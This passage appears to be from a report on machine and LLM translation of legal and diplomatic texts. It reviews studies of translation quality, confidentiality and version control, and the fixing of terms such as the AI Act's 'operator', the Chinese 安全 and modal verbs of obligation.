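Specialised LLMs can also be worse than general ones. In *TransLaw* (Xuan and Kit, 2026), a test on Hong Kong judgments, two versions of ChatLaw, a Chinese legal model, came eleventh and last out of thirteen. Xuan and Kit suspect that the general models ChatLaw was built on were weak. ChatLaw dates from 2023, and a legal model built on a current general model might do better.

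There is less evidence on AI translation of EU law than the publicity suggests. *Applying Large Language Models in Legal Translation* (Bajčić and Golenko, 2024), by two researchers at the University of Rijeka, is a literature review that tested no system, though the trade publication Slator presented it under a headline that could lead readers to expect a test, *Are Large Language Models Ready for Legal Translation*. In March 2024, Bajčić and Golenko searched two large databases for papers published since 2021 and found only one that tried an LLM on legal translation.

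That study, by Larroyed in 2023, tested translations from English into Portuguese of the first 120 to 150 words of the claims in each of 20 green energy patents. Patent Translate, an NMT system trained on patents, was more accurate on technical terms than ChatGPT, while GPT-4 did better on sentence structure and coherence. The models are old and the sample is tiny, but the result fits how NMT systems learn from aligned text.

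The European Commission's eTranslation is an NMT engine trained on the Commission's translation memory, a store of past sentences with their official translations. It should therefore do well on documents that repeat earlier EU law, but it has no obvious advantage outside that domain. In a 2022 study described by Bajčić and Golenko, DeepL, Google Translate and eTranslation all made more errors of terminology and accuracy than of fluency or style when translating a Spanish court order for pre-trial detention into English. None of the studies here compares eTranslation with a current LLM on EU legislation, the comparison an EU official would most want.

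### Language and type of text

Scores from different studies are not comparable because the graders and scales differ, so comparisons within a study are safer. For example, Claude's 94.6 on Swiss laws and Gemini's 84.7 on Hindi are not evidence that Hindi is harder to translate.

In the Swiss tests, quality was about the same in every direction between German, French and Italian. It was lower for translation out of English, which is surprising because the models were trained on more English than any other language. The likely reason is that the English versions of Swiss laws have no legal force, and the lawyers on the team found them occasionally less precise than the others. Machine-translating any other working translation is likely to cause the same loss of quality.

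The results for Romansh, which fewer than 50,000 people speak, were more typical of a small language. Claude and o1 translated well out of it, but every model did worse when translating into it, sometimes much worse. Most of the translation models, including MADLAD, do not support Romansh. A small state can therefore probably rely more on an LLM to read foreign rules in its own language than to produce a version of them for its citizens, or to write proposals in a foreign language that the model knows poorly.

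In *Large Language Models "Ad Referendum"* (Briva-Iglesias, Cavalheiro Camargo and Dogru, 2024), professional translators rated how two LLMs and Google Translate, a neural machine translation system, translated a contract of only 537 words in four language pairs. The LLMs did worse in Turkish than in Spanish, Catalan or Brazilian Portuguese, but GPT-4 (2023) still used terms more consistently in Turkish than Google Translate did.

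New legal concepts make the problem worse for countries that want to join the EU. Bajčić and Golenko point out that many EU terms have no established equivalent in languages such as Albanian, Serbian or Ukrainian, and that the terms translators choose before accession become part of national law afterwards. The same is true of new vocabulary, such as that of AI regulation, even in larger languages.

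In the Hindi test, quality also dropped markedly on sentences of 36 to 54 words, the longest it included, where the systems more often lost the context or invented content. Legal sentences are often longer. In Xuan and Kit's collection of Hong Kong judgments, about 40% of the aligned passages run to more than 54 words, and the longest has 702. The Swiss test set probably also makes the systems look better than they are, because Niklaus and colleagues preferred short laws, which are cheaper to evaluate. Translating a long technical regulation with annexes is a different task.

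### Comparison with human translators

Most of these studies have no human baseline, because they treat the official translation as the right answer. The Swiss lawyers used it as their reference and never scored it. Singh and colleagues did not have their experts rate a human translation into Hindi either. Such studies can show which system comes closest to the official text, but not whether a professional would have done better. The official translation can also be the one with the error, as with the Romanian state aid regulation.

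Xuan and Kit are the exception among the legal studies. Hong Kong needs Chinese versions of judgments that its top court writes in English, and translators can't keep up. Xuan and Kit's system, TransLaw, divides the job among seven LLM "agents", which are separate calls to a model with different instructions. One splits the judgment into sentences and keeps track of the earlier text, one looks up legal terms in the Department of Justice's glossary, and one translates. The other four check the translation for meaning, terms, citations and style, and send it back for up to three rounds of correction. GPT-4o, from 2024, was the best of thirteen models released between 2022 and early 2025. Its average score on two automatic metrics was 72.7 when it translated alone and 88.5 within TransLaw.

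Ten certified legal translators then compared three Chinese versions of one judgment from 2021: the official human translation, GPT-4o alone, and GPT-4o in TransLaw. They rated 200 passages from 0 to 10 without knowing which version was which. TransLaw scored highest on accuracy of legal meaning, and the official translation scored highest on coherence and on style. TransLaw scored highest overall, with accuracy counting for 60% of the total.

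This is a remarkable result for a model that is now more than two years old, but it covers only one judgment. The official Chinese text was probably online before GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model may have seen it. The mean accuracy rating also doesn't show whether GPT-4o's worst passages were worse than the human translator's, and the worst passages are the ones that matter for a treaty.

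Xuan and Kit estimate that a professional would charge about $1,390 to translate the 11,585-word judgment, while the model cost 35 cents. Adding a human editor at four cents a word brings the total to $464, a third of the professional's price. Four cents a word would not cover the clause-by-clause comparison by a linguist and a lawyer that an authentic text needs.

Zouhar and colleagues also included a human baseline for their general examples. Twenty-two bilingual reviewers rated a sample of 317. Without the rules in front of them, they gave the human translations 81 out of 100, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77 and Google Translate 39. With the rules, they gave 91, 68 and 28. The reviewers missed many of Gemini's mistakes until they saw the rules, but they had already noticed most of Google Translate's.

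### Serious errors in translations with good scores

Two studies of Arabic show what such errors look like in diplomatic material. *When machines meet gavel* (Elsayed, 2025) examined Egypt's oral argument before the International Court of Justice on 21 February 2024, in the advisory proceedings on the Israeli occupation. YouTube's speech recognition produced English captions, which Google's NMT system translated into Arabic sometime between the hearing and May 2025. Elsayed marked the errors by type and severity under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme, which deducts 10 points for a critical error, 5 for a major one and 1 for a minor one, then divides the total by the number of words.

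The system made 17 errors in 3,553 words, four of them critical. It translated *jus in bello*, the law on conduct in war, as "Bello's law" in one place, though correctly elsewhere, and turned "this august Court" into a court of the month of August. The speaker said that in 1967 international law recognised neither "preemptive nor preventive self-defense", and the system used the same Arabic word for both. Elsayed classed that error as only major, although much legal argument depends on the difference between striking an enemy who is about to attack and striking one who might attack later.

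The scores were nevertheless 99.2% for terminology, 98.8% for accuracy and 99.2% for fluency, and Elsayed calls the performance outstanding. Combined, the penalties give a score of about 97.4%. The formula is so lenient that 35 critical errors in a speech of this length, or one in every hundred words, would still leave a score of 90%. A buyer who sees a figure like 99% should ask for the list of critical errors behind it. Some of the errors came from the captions, which turned "Kosovo" into "kovo", so a written text would have given the system better input.

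Habtoor, Fallata and Alowedi (2026), in *AI Translation in the Diplomatic Field*, asked Gemini (version not stated) to translate two draft resolutions from the UN General Assembly's 2024 session into Arabic, paying attention to political and diplomatic terminology. One was on the occupied Syrian Golan and the other on decolonisation. Compared with the official Arabic, Gemini's translation weakened "grave concern" to "concern" and dropped "continued" from a phrase about military occupation. It also narrowed a reference to all territories that colonialism may have affected to those that are not yet independent. Where the Assembly "decides to entrust the Special Committee" with a task, Gemini's Arabic said the Assembly decides to move forward, without assigning the task to anyone.

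This study has no counts or scores, and some of the differences are trivial, such as "civilian persons" for "civilians". The serious ones matter more because the conditions were so favourable to Gemini. The Assembly passes resolutions on these subjects almost every year in much the same words, and the earlier Arabic versions are public, so Gemini had very likely seen them in training. A translation memory would have retrieved the previous year's sentence with "grave" in it.

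Some errors in the two studies are easier to notice than others. An Arabic reader would notice the mistake in a court of August, but not in "concern". The two texts are too different to support a general rule, but the contrast is consistent with the reviewers' difficulty with Gemini in the tests by Zouhar and colleagues. If LLMs make fewer errors but their errors are harder to notice, they lose part of their advantage when nobody checks the output against the original.

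### Which system to use

For a foreign law, a current general LLM is the best default because it can take instructions and a whole document at once, and the text is already public, so confidentiality is not a concern. Current models are very likely better than the ones in these studies, though how much better on legal text is unknown. An LLM can translate a long judgment for 35 cents, so cost is hardly a reason to prefer an NMT engine any more. An office may still prefer one if it already has an engine that applies its glossary strictly, or if it needs to screen thousands of pages quickly to see which ones deserve attention.

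For an unpublished negotiating draft, privacy and data security come before translation quality. Slator lists both among the problems that legal translation with LLMs still has to solve. Pasting the draft into a public website gives the company that runs it a copy. The contract determines how long the company keeps the text, whether its staff can read it, whether it may train models on it, and which country's authorities could demand it. An official who uses a free account has usually accepted terms that nobody in the ministry has read. Translating drafts of AI regulation also creates a conflict of interest, because the rules would bind the leading LLM developers. A government that uses such a company's service to translate draft incident reporting duties should at least have a contract that forbids any other use of the text.

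An institutional system avoids most of this. A Commission official who uses eTranslation keeps the text inside the EU's own service, and the output tends to follow the Commission's established terms. The drawbacks are a narrower range and possibly weaker translation of anything unlike past EU documents. Governments without such a system can run an open model on their own computers. An and colleagues cite data privacy and the need to keep processing in-house as reasons for studying small models. In their tests, the small models that skipped the reasoning step translated all 18,100 passages in about half an hour on a single graphics processor.

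The loss of quality may also be small. Mistral Small, a model from March 2025 whose weights anyone can download, scored 84.4 on COMET in their test, against 85.9 for o3. COMET tracks a lawyer's judgment poorly, so these scores show only that the two models are in the same range. An office should compare them on its own texts before relying on either.

Control over versions also favours the institutional system or the local model. A company can change a hosted system without renaming it, and it eventually withdraws old versions. Nobody can now repeat the test of Gemini on the Golan resolution, because nobody outside the team knows which version it used. A ministry would have the same problem if it had to explain, two years later, how a mistranslation got into its position paper. If it uses a hosted LLM, it should choose a dated version where the developer offers one, and file the version,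 the date and the instructions with each translation. An open model run locally stays the same until the ministry replaces its files.

Keeping the same version of a translation system matters most in a long negotiation, where delegates compare each new draft with the one before. If the system changes between drafts, the translation of an unchanged clause may change too, and a delegation may wrongly think the other side has weakened a duty. The simplest protection is to keep one version until the talks end. If the office switches to a better system before then, it should retranslate the earlier drafts with that system before comparing them with new ones.

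## Fixing legal and technical terms before translating

Using the same version of a system throughout a negotiation makes its word choices more consistent, but not necessarily correct. For legally important terms, it is safer to choose the equivalents before the system translates anything. The translator lists the terms that the document defines or uses in a fixed sense, chooses one equivalent for each, makes the system use it, and then checks every occurrence. Choosing the equivalents takes the most judgment, because the obvious one is sometimes wrong and sometimes no single word is adequate.

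### Listing the terms and choosing equivalents

Most laws define their main terms near the beginning. Article 3 of the EU AI Act had 68 definitions when the EU adopted it in 2024. The list of terms to settle before translating is always longer, because a law also borrows definitions from other laws and names authorities, procedures and earlier legislation.

The best equivalent is one that already has legal force in the target language. A dictionary may suggest a different one, as it would for the Act's term "operator". The Act distinguishes operators from deployers. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as a hospital with a diagnostic program. "Operator" covers deployers as well as the provider that developed the system, product manufacturers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. The German text has *Betreiber* for "deployer"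 and *Akteur*, literally "actor", for "operator". But *Betreiber* is the everyday German word for an operator, such as the firm that runs a power station, and the German text of the EU's 2016 directive on network security has *Betreiber wesentlicher Dienste* for "operators of essential services". A dictionary and a store of past EU translations would therefore both suggest *Betreiber* for "operator", which is the wrong word under the Act.

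The mistake would change who has to act. Under Article 79, an authority that finds an AI system in breach of the rules must require "the relevant operator" to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the German text used *Betreiber*, the order would apply to the hospital, which has nothing to recall, and not to the company that built the system or the importer that sold it. A literal translation from German into English could give duties to too many parties. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If a working translation used "operators" for *Betreiber*, those duties would also fall on importers and distributors that may never run the system.

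Consistent terminology can still be wrong, as it would be if a system wrote *Betreiber* for "operator" in every article. A rule that works for one language may also fail in another. The literal translation is correct in French, which has *déployeur* and *opérateur*.

If the document has no authentic version in the target language, the next best source for terms is the issuer's own translation, followed by earlier texts between the same parties. A new equivalent for an old term can look like a change of position, as happened with the verb in the 1979 communiqué that established US-China diplomatic relations. Large termbases, such as the UN's UNTERM and the EU's IATE, come next. IATE has about 935,000 entries in 26 languages, but far more terms in English than in smaller languages such as Latvian. Each entry on the translator's own list should give the place where the document defines the term,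 the source of the equivalent, and any tempting word to avoid. For example, the entry for "operator" would be "*Akteur*, from Article 3 of the German text; not *Betreiber*".

A ministry that needs terms from a whole body of law can have language models do much of the listing. In *Building from Scratch*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a legal term database from 35 Chinese statutes and their English and Japanese translations. They divided the work among LLM agents, as the TransLaw system does for Hong Kong judgments. Some agents extract clean text from PDFs and split it into articles. Others match each Chinese article with its translations, by article number and similarity of meaning, and try again if a match fails a check. This produced 5,172 articles in three languages. Another agent extracts pairs of terms from the matched articles, along with the sentence each one appears in. If the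 English or Japanese term is missing, an agent suggests one, and a last agent chooses among competing translations. At least two or three people, including translators and lawyers, oversee every stage. Meng and colleagues report better coverage and accuracy than with manual methods or standard tools.

The output of two of these agents needs checking. A term suggested by a model is not evidence of established usage, so the database should label it as a suggestion. Choosing one translation and discarding the rest is right when the others are mere variants, but wrong when the source word has two meanings. Meng and colleagues address this problem for words that look alike in Chinese and Japanese. The characters that mean "patent" in Japanese (特許) mean a special authorisation in Chinese (特许), where "patent" is 专利. They use English as a bridge to keep such pairs apart, which works if there is a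 settled English translation, but one of the most important words in Chinese AI policy does not have one.

### 安全: "safety" or "security"

The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) means both "safety" and "security", which English-language AI policy treats as different subjects. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to emphasise national security and crime, but a Chinese report of the change would normally use 安全 in both names.

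In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), Zhao (2026), of Wuhan University's school of cyber science, suggests that Chinese researchers keep 安全 for safety and use 安保 (*ānbǎo*) for security. 安保 now mostly refers to the protection of people and places, for example at an embassy. Zhao distinguishes the two concepts with a rule of thumb from Bloomfield and Rushby, specialists in the assurance of critical systems: safety is about harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security is about harm that the surroundings do to the system.

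Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers argue that they have a countermeasure for every hazard they identified. An attacker who gets past the signature check on software updates could invalidate that argument. If the Chinese review documents use 安全 for both safety hazards and attacks, the reviewers may check only whether the list of hazards is complete and never ask for evidence about the signature check.

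The strongest objection, which Zhao raises, is that laws, standards and textbooks have already fixed the usage. Zhao therefore leaves official titles alone and asks only that new papers, glossaries and engineering documents adopt the distinction. This is sensible, but the proposal will do little for anyone translating Chinese government texts, which will keep using 安全 for both safety and security. It is more useful for translation into Chinese. A government that sends Beijing a proposal on "safety and security" can follow another of Zhao's rules and put the English word in brackets after the Chinese one. Otherwise the translation may repeat 安全, as the German version of the Cyber Resilience Act does with *Sicherheit oder Sicherheit*. Using 安保 would be riskier in a diplomatic text, because a reader who doesn't know the proposal may think it refers to guards.

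The English translation of 安全 changed between two versions of a pledge by Chinese AI companies. In December 2024, seventeen companies promised to test their models, protect their data and set up teams to manage risk. Foreign governments had a particular reason to read the text closely, because an earlier set of international company pledges, the Seoul commitments, lacked broad Chinese support. Its organisers had approached Chinese firms, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Chinese title of the December pledge is 人工智能安全承诺, and the English text is the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). A successor came out in Shanghai in July 2025, and Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reprinted it in both languages. Its Chinese title still says 安全承诺, but its English title says "Security and Safety Commitments".

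The first commitment in the 2025 Chinese text uses 安全 six times, and the English translates it with both "safety" and "security" each time. In the same places, the 2024 English uses "safety" alone four times, for example in "safety teams" and "safety risk baselines", and both words twice. Since the later text builds on the earlier one, the translators probably changed how they translate 安全. But someone who compared only the English versions could conclude that the companies had extended their promise to cover attacks as well as accidents.

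Most of the choices in the 2025 translation are sensible. 安全 occurs 22 times in the seven commitments. The English translates it as both "safety" and "security" twelve times, as "security" alone seven times (always about data or infrastructure) and as "safety" alone twice (both times next to "reliability"), and omits it once. The translation of 安全治理, which means the governance of 安全, is wrong in the seventh commitment. The fifth correctly has "security and safety governance", but in the seventh the companies promise international cooperation on "AI safety, security and governance". This lists governance as a separate item, so only the English commits the companies to cooperate on AI governance in general.

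The 2024 English text has problems too. It lists bias and discrimination among "security risks", though by Zhao's rule they are matters of safety. It also names "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research" as a signatory. This is almost certainly DeepSeek, whose Chinese name, 深度求索, means something like "deep quest". The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, also counts DeepSeek among the companies that signed. An analyst who searched the English text for "DeepSeek" could have wrongly concluded that it had not signed, so the list of terms should include the names of companies and agencies.

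Official usage is no more consistent. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* notes that the official English text from a major Communist Party meeting in July 2024 called for oversight to ensure the "safety" of AI, while translations of some earlier documents used "security". China's main standard for generative AI services, 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求, is officially titled "Basic Security Requirements" in English, but a 2024 translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls it "Basic Safety Requirements". The later national version has 安全 in its title twice because the title begins with 网络安全技术, "cybersecurity technology". Analysts who cite the standard by different English titles may not realise they are discussing the same document.

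Neither "safety" nor "security" gives a foreign reader much idea of what this standard covers. The China Media Project reports that it lists 31 main 安全 risks, with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, at the top. Developers must test their models with at least 2,000 questions and update the questions monthly. Ten of the seventeen companies in the pledge contributed to the standards, and the China Media Project infers that 安全 in the pledge also refers primarily to political control. That is plausible given the companies' situation, since they cannot launch a model in China without meeting the standard. But the pledge discusses red-teaming, data poisoning and penetration tests and never mentions political content. A translator shouldn't write either reading into the text, but an analyst who quotes the pledge should know about both.

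The rule of one equivalent for each term therefore has to apply to phrases here, not to the bare word. A working list might begin like this:

| Chinese | English | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 网络安全 | cybersecurity | English name of China's Cybersecurity Law |
| 数据安全 | data security | English name of the Data Security Law |
| 功能安全 | functional safety | Engineering term for protection against failures, not attacks |
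| 信息安全 | information security | Exception: some vehicle standards have "cybersecurity" in their official English titles |
| 人工智能安全治理 | AI safety governance | English name of China's AI Safety Governance Framework |
| 安全 alone, of an AI system | safety and security, with a note | The Chinese has one word for both |

Translating 安全 as "safety and security" is a compromise. Suppose a Chinese rule required companies to report 安全 incidents. "Safety incidents" would leave out break-ins, and "security incidents" would leave out accidents. "Safety and security incidents" covers both, but it makes the rule appear to name two separate categories, so the entry needs a note explaining that the Chinese uses one broad word.

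### Two definitions for one term

Sometimes both sides agree on how to translate a term and still mean different things by it. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing tried to reduce this problem. Since October 2019 they have run unofficial talks between experts (a Track 2 dialogue) on AI and national security. The Chinese team includes retired senior colonels as well as academics.

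The two teams wrote parallel glossaries, one American and one Chinese, to gain "a precise understanding of each other's intended meanings" (Brookings, 2024). Separate definitions suit that aim better than a common one, which the teams would have had to negotiate. The compromise would probably have hidden the differences each side most needed to know about. The American experts drew on Defense Department documents where they could, and the Chinese experts drew on military dictionaries, national standards and government position papers. Brookings warns that none of the definitions is official.

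Both glossaries first appeared on 30 August 2024. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk, and each team wrote its own definitions of nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added those nine in March 2025 and one more in January 2026.

Brookings and Tsinghua CISS both have an entry for "meaningful human control" of weapons. Brookings sets three conditions: the people using the weapon make informed and conscious decisions, they know enough about the target and the circumstances to judge whether an attack is lawful, and the weapon's design and their own training give them effective control. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) notes that the phrase is not an official military term. It describes such control as human confirmation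 at critical points, such as when verifying a target and just before a strike. An officer who confirmed a strike with almost no information could meet the Chinese description but not the American one.

The Chinese original, Tsinghua CISS's *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), uses the heading 有目的的人类控制, literally "purposeful human control", whereas a literal translation of "meaningful" would be 有意义的. A program that translated this heading without a glossary could easily produce a phrase that American specialists would not search for. The Chinese definition also specifies a "final" confirmation (最后确认), but the English version omits "final".

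Brookings describes "loss of control" as people being unable to direct or oversee an AI system, perhaps because it is misaligned or can deceive, improve or copy itself. The entry for 失控 (*shīkòng*) in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) includes the failure of human oversight, but it also covers any AI system that does not work towards the objectives people intended. Read literally, that includes a delivery robot that goes to the wrong street. The entry also quotes a Chinese government framework that counts terrorists' use of AI to learn about nuclear or biological weapons as a form of 失控. English-language policy documents normally class this as "misuse", a separate category.

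The English version of that passage reverses the Chinese condition 如不能有效管控, "if there is no effective control", by translating it as "Without insufficient management". An attentive reader will correct the error, but it shows that even a text written to prevent misunderstanding needs to be checked against its original.

These differences have mattered more since May 2026, when the two countries' presidents agreed in Beijing to launch an official dialogue on AI (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). The governments had last held such talks in Geneva in May 2024. Beijing had not published an agenda by early September, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao, who is on the Chinese team in the unofficial talks, recommends that the governments start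 with emergency contact points and a way to notify each other of major AI incidents.

Suppose the two governments agreed to report any "loss of control", with 失控 in the Chinese text. If each used its own experts' definition, American officials would expect reports only about systems that people could no longer direct. Chinese officials might also expect a report when an American system had merely failed badly, and treat the lack of one as a breach, even though "loss of control" is a correct translation of 失控. The agreement should therefore define the term. Until it does, the term list should give both definitions beside the one pair of equivalents. The experts' glossaries are a good starting point, but an official definition from either government would replace them.

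### Making the system use the terms

NMT developers have three main ways to impose a chosen term. In constrained decoding, the program considers several possible translations at once and accepts only those that contain the required word. Another method replaces the term with a code before translation and swaps in the chosen equivalent afterwards. Both can guarantee that the word appears, but not that it has the right ending. In German, for example, *Akteur* can become *Akteurs*, *Akteure* or *Akteuren* depending on the sentence, and the glossary usually lists only one form. The third method trains the network on sentences with the desired translation written next to the source term, so that it learns to copy the word and inflect it. This usually gets the grammar right but doesn't guarantee that the chosen term appears.

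With an LLM, the user puts the term list in the instructions, and the model can inflect the words and follow a note such as "not *Betreiber*". Human-written rules had a large effect in the tests by Zouhar and colleagues, which suggests that such notes are worth writing. *TERMJUDGE* (September 2026) measured the effect of a glossary on its own, using four open LLMs with 8 to 22 billion parameters. The models translated research papers and conference talks on language technology from English into French. For each passage, the researchers either gave plain instructions or added the glossary's translations of the terms in that passage.

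| Text | Glossary in the instructions | Expected term | Acceptable variation | Wrong term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | No | 72.2% | 11.6% | 11.7% |
| Papers | Yes | 78.5% | 9.2% | 8.4% |
| Talks | No | 67.5% | 9.2% | 18.6% |
| Talks | Yes | 79.2% | 7.5% | 9.3% |

The glossary halved the share of wrong terms in the talks and cut it by more than a quarter in the papers. All four models improved on both kinds of text. CometKiwi, a general quality metric, mostly gave higher scores to the translations made without the glossary, so an office relying on such a score might have abandoned the glossary.

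The figures are limited evidence for treaties for two reasons. A program scored the terms and automatically counted any match with the glossary as correct, so some of the improvement comes from the scoring method. The texts were also scientific and the models small, and a large current LLM would probably make fewer errors both with and without the glossary. Even so, about one term in twelve in the papers was still wrong after the models were given the correct translation, which is reason enough not to skip the last step.

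### Checking every occurrence

The simplest check is to list every sentence containing a term alongside its translation. A program can do this in seconds, and it should search in both directions. For the AI Act, it would flag any English sentence with "operator" whose German version lacks a form of *Akteur*, and any German sentence with *Betreiber* whose English version lacks "deployer". The second search finds cases in which the system used a word reserved for one term to translate something else.

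Matching words in this way flags many correct translations as errors. A translator may shorten a long term after its first mention, or expand an abbreviation, without changing the meaning. TermJudge, the program behind the figures on glossaries, is meant to separate such variation from errors. It starts from a glossary and the source text aligned with its translation. A search tool finds each occurrence of each term, including variants that the glossary doesn't list, and an LLM identifies the words that translate it. TermJudge then runs five more steps.

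1. TermJudge sets an expected translation for each form of the term. This is the glossary's translation if there is one, and otherwise the one that the system used most often in the document, unless an LLM judges that to be wrong and replaces it.
2. It compares each translation with the expected one, ignoring inflection. A match passes without further checks. If a form of a term occurs only once and the glossary has no translation for it, there is nothing independent to compare, so the translation always goes to the next step.
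3. An LLM judge looks at each mismatch in context, with the glossary entry and the earlier translations of the term, and decides whether it is an error. If so, it chooses one of 13 types, such as an invented literal translation or an everyday word in place of the technical one.
4. If the mismatch is not an error, the judge decides whether the variation has a good reason, such as an explanation at first mention, or is merely inconsistent.
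5. TermJudge copies each verdict on an error to identical translations of the same form, which saves calls to the LLM. It then averages the penalties over all occurrences, so a lower score is better.

The researchers tested the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, on 3,373 occurrences of terms in ten geoscience papers that specialists had marked by hand. In 77.5% of cases, it agreed with the specialists on whether there was an error. It found 61% of the errors, and 63% of the occurrences it flagged were real errors. It rarely identified the exact type of error. Most worryingly, it accepted invented literal translations as real French terms in 40 of 65 cases.

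TermJudge did better at ranking systems. On 50 biomedical documents in ten translations, its scores agreed with human reviewers' marks more closely than those of any of the ten alternatives, at 0.844 on a scale where chance is about 0.59. The next best reached 0.803, too close to be sure that TermJudge is better. TermJudge could therefore help an office choose between two systems or two glossaries, but it would miss about two in five errors in a translation.

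Legal texts would need different settings. The penalty scale gives four penalty points to a term left in the source language and one to an established term for a neighbouring concept. In a regulation, the second error should get the larger penalty, because a German reader will immediately notice an untranslated "operator" but will assume *Betreiber* is correct. The automatic pass in the second step is also risky for ambiguous words. If the glossary gives "safety" for 安全, TermJudge will approve "data safety" and "infrastructure safety" without sending them to the judge, so the glossary needs entries for whole phrases.

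A mistake in the glossary would also go unnoticed. If someone had entered *Betreiber* for "operator", the system would use it, the automatic check would find a perfect match in every article, and the recall duty would fall on the hospital. A lawyer who knows the subject should therefore review the term list before the system uses it, and compare every sentence that puts a duty on an "operator" with the original.

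## Checking modal verbs and other marks of obligation

A term list works for "operator" because the AI Act defines the word once and the German text has one equivalent for it. Modal verbs are harder to check because their meaning can depend on the type of document. "Must" imposes a duty in a British statute but not in an international technical standard. The Chinese word 应当 means "shall" in a Chinese law and "should" in the Chinese text of the Paris Agreement. French texts state many duties without a modal verb. A checker therefore has to know how each language marks a duty in the type of document being translated, and then compare the duties one by one.

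### How English, French and Chinese mark a duty

English-language treaties and EU laws mark duties with "shall". British statutes used to do the same, but Duan's *A Corpus-Based Study on Modal Verbs in the Chinese-English Translation* cites research that found "shall" close to disappearing from them. British drafters now mostly write "must". Li's 2007 study of modal verbs in English legal texts, *英语法律文本中主要情态动词的作用及其翻译*, calls "shall" the hardest of these verbs to translate into Chinese.

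Technical standards follow stricter rules. The drafting rules shared by the two main international standards bodies reserve "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations, "may" for permission and "can" for possibility (ISO/IEC, 2021). "Must" is only for constraints from outside the document, as in a note that buildings in Japan must resist earthquakes. A translator who writes "must" for a requirement in a standard therefore leads a trained reader to think the duty comes from elsewhere. "May not" can cause a worse misreading. English laws often use it for prohibitions, but an earlier edition of the ISO/IEC rules defined it as "it is not required that", which would turn a ban into a free choice. The 2021 edition bars "may not" as a substitute for "shall not" and discourages negative permissions because they are ambiguous.

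French laws usually state duties in the plain present tense. In 2008 the French Constitutional Council held that the present tense has imperative force, rejecting the argument that a new labour code had weakened the rules by using it to replace many explicit phrases of obligation. The French text of the AI Act follows the same convention. Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems *prennent des mesures techniques et organisationnelles appropriées*. A literal translation is "take appropriate technical and organisational measures", which sounds like a description of what deployers already do. The English text has "shall take". In ISO standards, by contrast, the present tense generally conveys information, according to drafting guidance from ANSI, the American standards body.

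The correct French translation of "should" also depends on the type of document. Treaties normally use *devrait*, but ISO/IEC forbid it for recommendations in French standards, presumably because it can also express an expectation, as in "the test should take an hour". French standards use *il convient de* instead. ISO/IEC also warn that *pouvoir* can mean either permission or possibility.

Chinese statutes use 应当 for a duty, 可以 for permission and 不得 for a prohibition. The 2022 rules on national standards from China's State Administration for Market Regulation use two of these words in a single article. Authorities 可以 ("may") set national standards for technical requirements that need to be uniform across the country, and 应当 ("shall") set mandatory ones where health, national security or the environment is at stake. A translation that used "China will set standards" in both places would lose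 the difference between permission and duty.

必须 ("must") also marks a duty. According to drafting guidelines that the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission issued in 2009, it does not differ in substance from 应当, though a dictionary may make it look stronger, and laws should normally use 应当. 可以 is less clear-cut in everyday Chinese. *Usage Patterns of Two-character Modals in Modern Chinese*, a statistical study of modern usage, groups it with 能够 ("be able to") and not with the words for obligation, so a program may well translate it as "can" where a law grants permission.

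Chinese standards use another set of words. The national rules for drafting them, *标准化工作导则 第1部分* (2020), usually cited as GB/T 1.1, have been in force since October 2020. They follow the ISO/IEC scheme, with 应 for "shall", 宜 for "should" and 可 for "may". Huang's (2020) lecture slides on these rules, *GB/T 1.1—2020 标准化工作导则 第 1 部分*, quote the definition of a standard, including a note that standards 宜 ("should") be based on the combined results of science, technology and experience. The international definition has "should" at the same point.

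| Meaning | English treaty | French law | Chinese statute | ISO/IEC standard in English | Chinese standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | shall | present tense, sometimes *doit* | 应当, occasionally 必须 | shall | 应 |
| Prohibition | shall not, may not | *ne peut*, *il est interdit de* | 不得, 禁止 | shall not | 不应 |
| Recommendation | should | *devrait* | rare | should | 宜 |
| Permission | may | *peut* | 可以 | may | 可 |

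### How a recommendation becomes a requirement

An international standard for AI companies might contain the recommendation "Providers should record every incident." In a Chinese standard, the correct translation is 提供者宜记录每起事件. A translation program could easily write 提供者应记录每起事件 instead, because 应 is the short, formal version of 应该 and 应当, the ordinary translations of "should", while 宜 is uncommon outside technical writing. A Chinese engineer who knows GB/T 1.1, the national rules for drafting standards, will read the version with 应 as a requirement. Someone who later translates it into English by the same rules will write "Providers shall record every incident", so the recommendation becomes a requirement even though both word choices are defensible.

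Translating the Chinese back into English is a common check, but it can hide this error. The program that chose 应 for "should" may well turn 应 back into "should", so the English matches the original even though the Chinese imposes a requirement. When 应 correctly translates "shall", it may also come back as "should", and the user will then change a correct translation.

The force of 应 also depends on the standard. Huang explains that national standards numbered GB are mandatory and those numbered GB/T are recommended. A requirement in a GB/T standard binds a company only if the company claims to meet it or another rule obliges the company to. "Shall" is the right translation of 应 in both, but an analyst who reports that China "requires" something should check the number first. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), who work on occupational safety standards in Germany, warn that a judge in a dispute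 may still expect a company to have known and followed content that the standard did not strictly require.

### Article 4.4 of the Paris Agreement

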